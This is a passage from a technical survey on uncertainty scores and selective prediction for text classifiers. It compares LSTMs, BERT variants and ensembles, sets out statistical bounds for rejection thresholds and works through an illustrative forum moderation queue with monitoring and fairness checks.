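Only the English task labels whole texts. The study compared eight types of network. Five were LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time, and were trained from scratch. The other three were BERT models: one with MC dropout, one with the Gaussian process layer of SNGP and one trained for the density score DDU. The only ensemble consisted of ten LSTMs.

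The English results with all 15,000 commands are below. AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates ordinary commands from 1,000 requests that fit none of the intents. Kendall's tau here measures how closely the commands' ranking by uncertainty matches their ranking by loss. For each network, the paper reports whichever uncertainty score did best.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | Kendall's tau |
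|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble of LSTMs | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| BERT with MC dropout | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BERT trained for DDU | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Tau is the closest of these measures to selective prediction, and BERT trained for DDU has the best result on it. Its 0.87 apparently came from an ordinary softmax score on that network, not from its density. The BERT used with MC dropout failed to train properly, so its result can't count against the method. It labelled only 45% of the commands correctly, with a standard deviation of 16 points over five seeds. SNGP didn't converge on English and reached accuracies of only 18 to 22% on the other two languages.

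Ulmer and colleagues found, surprisingly, that when models trained on Danish news were tested on Danish tweets, uncertainty tracked the loss best in the models trained on the least data. More training data made the BERT models better at distinguishing tweets from news, but it made their uncertainty a poorer guide to which words in the tweets they would get wrong. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that longer exposure to the task makes a pre-trained network lose features that would have raised its uncertainty.

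The same weakness appears in a different form with the largest training sets. The table gives Kendall's tau between uncertainty and loss for individual tokens.

| Network | Danish news | Danish tweets | Finnish, same source | Finnish, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Ensemble of LSTMs | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| BERT with MC dropout | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
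| BERT trained for DDU | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

In Danish, BERT's figures fell by more than half on tweets while the LSTMs' barely changed, so the LSTMs overtook BERT. In Finnish, every network's figures fell by a third or more, and BERT trained for DDU stayed ahead. The paper's general conclusion that networks without pre-training give more reliable estimates outside the training domain therefore depends heavily on the Danish result, which comes from a test set of only 109 tweets.

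The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of training set size. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a BERT with 1,000 Danish sentences saw each one about four times as often as a BERT with 4,000. We would normally expect more repetition to cause overconfidence, which makes the better result with less data harder to explain. For English, Ulmer and colleagues found that the networks changed little with more data, except for BERT with MC dropout, which got worse, and its training was unstable anyway.

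A developer with 1,000 labelled texts can't tell from these results which family of scores to prefer. Density-based distances will probably get worse first as data becomes scarce, because estimating their covariance matrix takes thousands of texts. One could test this directly by fine-tuning one transformer on subsets of several text classification datasets and comparing all four families for each subset.

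### Rescaling an ensemble's disagreement

Less data should make the members of an ensemble disagree more, but nothing in ordinary training ensures that they disagree by the right amount. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that batch size, dropout rate and the choice between full and resampled training sets all change the disagreement, and that developers usually set them for other reasons. Their method adjusts the disagreement after training with two constants. It divides every member's logits by *c*₁, as temperature scaling does, and multiplies each member's deviation from the average logits by *c*₂. It then converts each member's logits to probabilities and averages the probabilities.

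Suppose an ensemble of three members classifies posts with two labels. The members give one post logit gaps of 1, 1 and 1, and another post gaps of 3, 1.5 and 0. The average probabilities are 0.73 and 0.76, so the first post looks riskier. With *c*₂ = 2 and *c*₁ = 1, the first post's gaps don't change, because the members agree on it. The second post's gaps become 4.5, 1.5 and −1.5, and its average probability falls to 0.66, so it now looks riskier than the first. Temperature scaling of the averaged probabilities can't change which post ranks as riskier.

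On six text classification tasks with ensembles of fine-tuned language models, the method lowered log loss by up to 15% and one minus AUROC by up to 40% compared with other calibration methods. Heiss and colleagues choose the constants on held-out texts from the training source. If none of these texts resemble later posts, they give no basis for judging how much the ensemble members should disagree about those posts.

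### Calibration and ranking across base models

Research on base models began with calibration. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared BERT and RoBERTa with two smaller networks without such pre-training. They trained classifiers on three tasks and tested each one on data from its training source and from a harder source.

| Training and test data | BERT, accuracy | BERT, calibration error | RoBERTa, accuracy | RoBERTa, calibration error |
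|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, tested on SNLI | 90.0 | 2.5 | 91.2 | 1.9 |
| SNLI, tested on MNLI | 73.5 | 7.0 | 78.8 | 3.6 |
| SWAG, tested on SWAG | 79.4 | 2.5 | 82.5 | 1.8 |
| SWAG, tested on HellaSWAG | 34.5 | 12.6 | 41.7 | 11.9 |

In SWAG and HellaSWAG, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four options. On HellaSWAG, the simplest network without pre-training had a calibration error of 40%. The pre-trained models were better calibrated than people expected of such large networks, but their calibration was much worse on unfamiliar data. The best temperature for BERT was between 1.0 and 1.3 on the three training sources, 1.4 on MNLI and 3.6 on HellaSWAG. A temperature fitted on familiar texts therefore corrects too little on unfamiliar ones.

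Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains the classifier to give the true label a probability of 0.9 and split the rest among the other labels. With RoBERTa, it cut the calibration error on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1% but raised it on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%. They did not measure how well the probabilities ranked errors. Varshney and colleagues later tested label smoothing for selective prediction and found no consistent or considerable gain over ordinary SR.

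Xiao and colleagues extended the comparison to 120 combinations of base model, size, training loss and uncertainty method. They used base (109 to 140 million parameters) and large (335 to 350 million) versions of BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The domain shifts in the three tasks were from film reviews to restaurant reviews, from MNLI to SNLI, and from SWAG to HellaSWAG.

Their results on calibration are:

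- All five base models became worse calibrated outside the training domain, XLNet most of all.
- The large models were better calibrated than the base ones in new domains and slightly worse in the training domain, except on SWAG.
- Temperature scaling reduced calibration error the most, followed by MC dropout with ten passes and then ensembles of five.
- A Bayesian version of the classification layer made calibration worse.

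This order of methods doesn't show which one sends the right texts to a moderator. Temperature scaling comes first, although it doesn't change the ranking of two-label predictions. Xiao and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy for the four methods but did not report how well each ranked errors.

The ranking comparison of the five base models used ordinary softmax confidence and the reversed pair proportion. ELECTRA had the lowest (best) values, but it also made the fewest errors, and this measure rewards accuracy as well as ranking. Suppose two classifiers both rank errors with an AUROC of 0.85, but one gets 10% of its labels wrong and the other 6%. Their reversed pair proportions are 0.0135 and 0.0085, a difference of more than a third that comes entirely from accuracy. ELECTRA is a sound choice because it makes fewer errors and leaves fewer misordered pairs. AUROC or normalised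 AURC would be needed to establish whether its confidence ranks its own errors better than RoBERTa's does.

The base model can also change how the scores rank, as it did for SR and MD on Jigsaw, so results for one base model are only a rough guide to results for another, even on the same texts.

### Newer encoders and fine-tuned decoders

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test uncertainty scores on newer base models. The best known of these models is ModernBERT, which Warner and colleagues released in 2024 as a replacement for BERT. Developers also fine-tune decoders, which are designed to generate text, by adding a classification layer.

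*MADE*, the benchmark of medical device reports, tests both encoders and decoders. With entropy as the score, its Ettin encoders, which use the ModernBERT architecture, achieved 0.38 of a perfect ranking's improvement with 150 million parameters, 0.44 with 400 million and 0.46 with one billion. Llama decoders with a classification layer achieved 0.52 with one billion parameters, 0.46 with three billion and 0.47 with eight billion. Larger models ranked reports better only among the encoders. *MADE* trained each model only once, so gaps of 0.05 could be due to chance.

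Decoders fine-tuned to write out the labels did better, with 0.56 for a one-billion-parameter Ettin decoder and 0.63 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The benchmark used the best of five token-based scores for each of these models, which slightly inflates their results. Entropy alone still averaged 0.58, so the selection explains little of their lead. *MADE* used only entropy for models with a classification layer, so its results can't establish whether MC dropout, ensembles or distances would have ranked the reports better.

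*Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) reports a best temperature of 2.15 for ModernBERT-large fine-tuned to detect machine-written text, well above the 1.0 to 1.4 that suited BERT and RoBERTa on familiar data. This doesn't show that ModernBERT is more overconfident in general, because the team trained it with a loss based on AUROC, which rewards ranking texts correctly but doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

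Much recent research still uses the older models. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) tests four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, from 4 to 355 million parameters, and leaves out decoders because generating text adds complications unrelated to classification. Hossain and colleagues also test only models from the BERT family. Because the published rankings come almost entirely from base models released between 2018 and 2020, a developer who fine-tunes ModernBERT or a Llama model today has to compare SR with the alternatives on held-out texts.

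## Choosing a score and setting the threshold

The operator first has to decide whether to fix the coverage, because the number of moderators is limited, or the error rate. Comparing SR with the alternatives on held-out texts then requires a few hundred known errors and some care about which texts are used for which purpose.

Cancer registries are an example of the second case. *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* (2024) set accuracy targets for classifying pathology reports and tried to reject as few reports as possible. Its methods work on already trained networks and rejected fewer reports than a classifier trained specially to abstain, so a developer can start with an existing classifier.

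### Three sets of held-out texts

The developer splits the labelled texts that the classifier never trained on into three sets:

- The tuning set is for reading errors and for choosing settings, such as the shrinkage in a covariance matrix or the weight in a hybrid score.
- The threshold set is for comparing the finalists and fixing the threshold.
- The test set is for measuring coverage and selective risk once, at the end.

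Using the same set to choose a score, set its threshold and test it makes the chosen score look too good. Suppose 20 variants are equally good and each catches about 40 errors, give or take 5. If their results are independent, the best of them will catch about 49 by luck. Posts from the same thread or user should stay in the same set, because near-copies in two sets would make the test too easy.

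### From SR to a second score

SR comes first because it costs nothing. At the intended coverage, the developer lists the errors that SR failed to withhold, starts with the most confident and reads about 50. Three people label each text without seeing the original label, and their answers sort the errors:

| What the three people find | Kind of error | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree with each other | Ambiguous | Averaging: MC dropout in all layers or an ensemble, scored with SMP |
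| They agree with the original label, and the training data hold nothing similar | Unfamiliar | MD or RDE, alone or in a hybrid with SR |
| They agree with the classifier | Mislabelled | New labels |
| They agree with the original label, and similar training texts exist | Learned wrongly | More training data, a stronger base model or an ensemble of different base models |

To check for similar training texts, the developer should search by words as well as by hidden representation. If the network maps a Pidgin greeting close to ordinary insults, the greeting will look familiar in a search by hidden representation, even if no training text shares its wording.

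No uncertainty score can repair wrong labels, and wrong labels in the held-out sets make every score look worse than it is. Rabanser and Papernot recommend collecting several labels per text to estimate how often people disagree, and using software that flags likely labelling mistakes.

This sorting only determines which scores to try first. On the toxicity datasets, the best score sometimes changed with the base model, so choosing one still requires a direct comparison.

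### What each score costs

| Score | Extra training runs | Copies of the weights | Passes per text | Training texts needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR, margin, entropy | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| MC dropout | 0 | 1 | usually 10 to 50 | no |
| Ensemble of five | 4 | 5 | 5 | only to train the members |
| MD | 0 | 1, plus class centres and a matrix | 1 | once |
| HUQ with MD | 0 | as for MD, plus reference values | 1 | once, plus labelled texts for tuning |

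The last column matters when a contractor delivers a classifier without its training data, because SR and MC dropout still work but the density-based distances don't. NUQ and the local outlier factor also need the training representations stored for as long as the classifier is in use.

In 2026, Khallaf and Sharoff measured 1.6 seconds per test fold for SR, 5.8 for MD and 21.1 for 20 dropout passes. If a fold held a fifth of their 6,215 sentences, 10,000 similar texts would take about 13 seconds with SR, 47 with MD and 170 with dropout. A forum with that many posts can ignore the difference, but it matters for a service that must answer within milliseconds or process hundreds of millions of posts.

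In the 2023 tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, an ensemble of five added 400% to the running time, while MD or HUQ added only about 5% on most datasets. In the 2026 timings, MD more than tripled the running time, so its overhead evidently depends on the implementation. Those timings may also not all cover the same steps, because the local outlier factor took 1.3 seconds, less than SR, even though it also needs a pass through the network. A developer should time the code they plan to use before ruling out a score.

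### Comparing two scores on the same predictions

The bootstrap comparison described earlier for AURC also works at a single coverage, where it is called a paired bootstrap. The developer resamples the threshold set about 2,000 times. In each sample, the developer uses each score to withhold the same share of posts that the operator will withhold in use, such as 10%, and records the difference between the scores in the number of errors among the remaining posts. The result is the range of the middle 95% of these differences.

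Pairing narrows the range because both scores catch or miss many of the same errors, and these cancel out in every sample. If one candidate also changes the predicted labels, as an ensemble does, each system keeps its own labels and the comparison covers the total gain from labels and scores.

The score that needs more compute is worth keeping only if it does better across the whole range at the coverage in use and the gain justifies the extra compute. A better AURC isn't enough. The result applies only to this trained classifier. Fine-tuning with another seed produces different errors, so the developer should repeat the comparison after each retraining.

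### A threshold with a guarantee

Setting the threshold for a fixed review budget requires no labels. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score that 10% of the threshold set exceeds. According to Rabanser and Papernot, the error in coverage is typically on the order of √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*), where *c* is the target coverage and *m* is the number of texts. With 2,000 texts and 90% coverage, that is about 0.7 percentage points.

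A tolerated error rate does require labels. If the developer simply picks the highest coverage at which the observed selective risk meets the target, the true risk will often be higher, because the choice favours thresholds where the sample was lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore compare the target with an upper bound on the risk. For *k* errors among *n* accepted texts, the bound is the value of *b* that solves

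Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over *j* = 0 to *k*

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true risk were *b*. The developer picks δ, the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. The formula works because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves, the number of errors among *n* accepted texts follows a binomial distribution when the threshold is fixed in advance. This holds for any score, even one that ranks texts badly.

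If the classifier accepts 500 texts from the threshold set and gets 10 of them wrong, the observed risk is 2% and the bound with δ = 0.05 is 3.4%. *ShiftGuard* uses an equivalent form, the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*) distribution, so a spreadsheet can compute the bound as BETA.INV(0.95, 11, 490). More data tightens the bound. With 100 errors among 5,000 accepted texts, the observed risk is still 2% but the bound is 2.4%.

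Trying several thresholds gives luck more chances. The usual correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, which raises the bound for the same 10 errors in 500:

| Thresholds tried | δ for each | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 5.0% |

A target of 4% is therefore met if the developer tried one threshold and missed if the developer tried ten.

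Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to limit the number of thresholds tested. They test the middle threshold, move towards higher coverage if the bound is below the target and towards lower coverage otherwise, and repeat. For *m* texts this takes log₂ *m* steps, rounded up, or 10 steps for 1,000 texts. Their proof does not address the fact that the error counts at earlier steps determine which threshold the search tests next. The correction still holds if the true risk rises steadily with coverage, but real risk-coverage curves sometimes dip.

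Their published image results are also a poor check on new code, because the reported bound doesn't match the corrected formula. For a target risk of 1% on CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.001, they report a bound of 0.99% and an observed risk of 0.79% at 78% coverage of about 5,000 images. That is about 31 errors among 3,900 accepted images, for which the formula with their correction gives a bound of about 1.5%.

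A developer can avoid the problem with the search by fixing the list of thresholds before looking at any labels. *ShiftGuard* does this and counts every combination of score and threshold in its correction, so a developer can compare scores and set the threshold on the same data. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) covers thresholds taken from the data, such as the score of the 1,800th most certain text. The binomial bound stays valid if the developer fixes the rank in advance and counts errors only among the texts ranked above it.

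Another method needs no correction. *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it until the bound exceeds the target. The scan fails only if it passes the first threshold whose true risk is too high, and the chance of that is at most δ. But even with no errors, the strictest threshold must accept at least 74 texts to meet a 4% target at δ = 0.05, so a scan that starts with fewer stops at once. *Learn then Test* (2021) frames the check as a hypothesis test. If the true risk were 4%, the probability of 10 or fewer errors in 500 texts would be about 1%, which is low enough when testing one threshold but not when testing ten.

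*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a different kind of bound, based on how much the chosen threshold would change if the data changed slightly. The developer estimates this change with a bootstrap.

All these guarantees assume that the threshold set and the later posts are independent draws from the same population. A shift in the data breaks this assumption. Suppose the true selective risk is 4% and the bound is 5%, and then a tenth of the accepted posts start to come from a new Pidgin-speaking community, and the classifier gets 25% of those posts wrong. The overall risk rises to 6.1%, but the calculated bound is still 5%. Even without a shift, the guarantee covers only the long-run error rate, so the rate on a single day can exceed the bound.

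### An illustrative queue of 10,000 posts

All figures in this example are invented. A forum receives 10,000 posts a day, and its moderators can read 1,000 of them, so coverage is 90%. The classifier mislabels 8% of posts. The operator has 6,000 labelled posts and puts 2,000 in each held-out set, so the classifier makes about 160 errors on each set.

On the tuning set, SR withholds 200 posts, 70 of them misclassified, and leaves 90 errors among the posts it accepts. The operator reads the 50 errors with the highest confidence. Of these, 23 are unfamiliar (mostly Pidgin and gaming slang), 12 are ambiguous, 9 are mislabelled in the tuning set and 6 are neither unfamiliar nor ambiguous. The operator therefore tries a hybrid of SR and MD, chooses its weight on the tuning set and stores that set's scores as a fixed reference for computing ranks.

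The threshold set gives the following counts of errors:

| | Hybrid withholds | Hybrid accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SR withholds | 56 | 14 |
| SR accepts | 32 | 58 |

The hybrid catches 88 errors and SR catches 70, a gain of 18. Only the 46 errors that one score catches and the other misses affect the comparison. A paired bootstrap would put the gain between about 5 and 31. Resampling separately for each score would give a range from about −6 to 42, which includes zero, and the operator might have wrongly concluded that the two scores were equally good.

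The hybrid leaves 72 errors among 1,800 accepted posts, or 4.0%. Because the operator compared two scores, each bound uses half of the 0.05, and the upper bound on the hybrid's error rate is about 5.0%. On the test set, the same threshold withholds 207 posts and leaves 74 errors among the other 1,793, or 4.1%.

Kivlichan and colleagues assume that moderators never make mistakes. The last column drops that assumption and has moderators mislabel 5% of what they read.

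| Posts chosen for review | Wrong labels among the 1,000 reviewed | Wrong labels left, perfect moderators | Wrong labels left, moderators right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80 | 720 | 770 |
| By SR | 350 | 450 | 500 |
| By the hybrid | 440 | 360 | 410 |

Moderators who are right on 95% of all posts will probably do worse on the posts that confuse a classifier, since many of those confuse people too.

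The operator keeps the hybrid because it prevents about 90 wrong labels a day and needs only one pass per post. If the same gain had required an ensemble, the operator would have had to weigh it against four extra training runs at every update. For forums where a moderator must approve every removal, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest a queue that mixes very toxic posts with very uncertain ones.

### Signs of trouble in live use

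Some failures are programming mistakes. If dropout stays off, every MC dropout pass gives the same result, so PV and BALD are zero for every post and SMP equals SR. The opposite mistake is to leave dropout on while computing SR or MD, which gives the same post a different score each time.

A hybrid score needs the same reference set every day. If the software ranks each batch of posts only against itself, it withholds exactly 10% of every batch, however easy or difficult the posts are. A post's score then depends on which other posts arrived that hour. The operator can detect this by submitting the same post in two different batches and comparing the scores.

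If a covariance matrix can't be inverted, the software may use a pseudo-inverse without warning, which makes the problem easy to miss. The average squared distance from the training texts to their own class centres should be close to the number of dimensions, such as 768. If it is much lower, the matrix has directions with no variance. If it is about right on the training texts but several times higher on held-out texts from the same source, the variance estimates are probably too small, though memorised training texts can have a similar effect. Shrinkage or more training texts should help with either covariance problem.

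If many posts near the threshold have exactly the same score, moving the threshold slightly makes coverage jump. Rabanser and Papernot recommend storing scores with higher precision or adding a tiny random number to each.

A drifting rejection rate suggests that the incoming posts have changed. With 10,000 posts a day and a true rejection rate of 10%, chance moves the daily figure by about 0.3 percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain several days at 12%. A steady rate is weaker evidence that the posts have not changed, because a classifier can accept unfamiliar posts with high confidence. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest statistical tests that compare the representations of new and old texts.

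Neither check measures the error rate. Moderators label only the posts that the system withholds, so the operator needs to audit a random sample of accepted posts to estimate how many are misclassified. In an audit of 500, a selective risk of 4% would produce about 20 errors and a risk of 8% about 40, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

Withholding predictions can also help some groups far more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested SR on five datasets, two of them text datasets classified with BERT. For MNLI, it grouped examples by their true label and by whether the sentences contain negation words. When coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

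The news-site comments were grouped by toxicity and by whether they mention Christianity. Accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the classifier withheld more predictions. The worst groups had unusually many confident errors, which SR accepts. MC dropout gave similar results. Jones and colleagues got better results by training the classifier to be about equally accurate in every group, but this requires knowing each training example's group.

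An operator should report coverage and selective risk for each class and each identifiable group. Low coverage in one group means that its members wait longer for a decision. Normal coverage with high selective risk means that the score is missing the model's errors on that group's texts. The cause can also be deliberate, as Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate uncertainty scores to deny service to chosen people while the model's accuracy stays high.

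Error rates can differ just as much between classes. If 500 of the 10,000 posts are toxic and 250 of the 360 remaining errors are toxic posts labelled harmless, half of all toxic posts stay up, although selective risk is only 4%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) sets two thresholds on the classification score. Posts below the lower one get one label, posts above the upper one get the other, and posts in between go to a person. The method sets both thresholds using independent calibration data, so the operator can choose a separate limit for each type of error.
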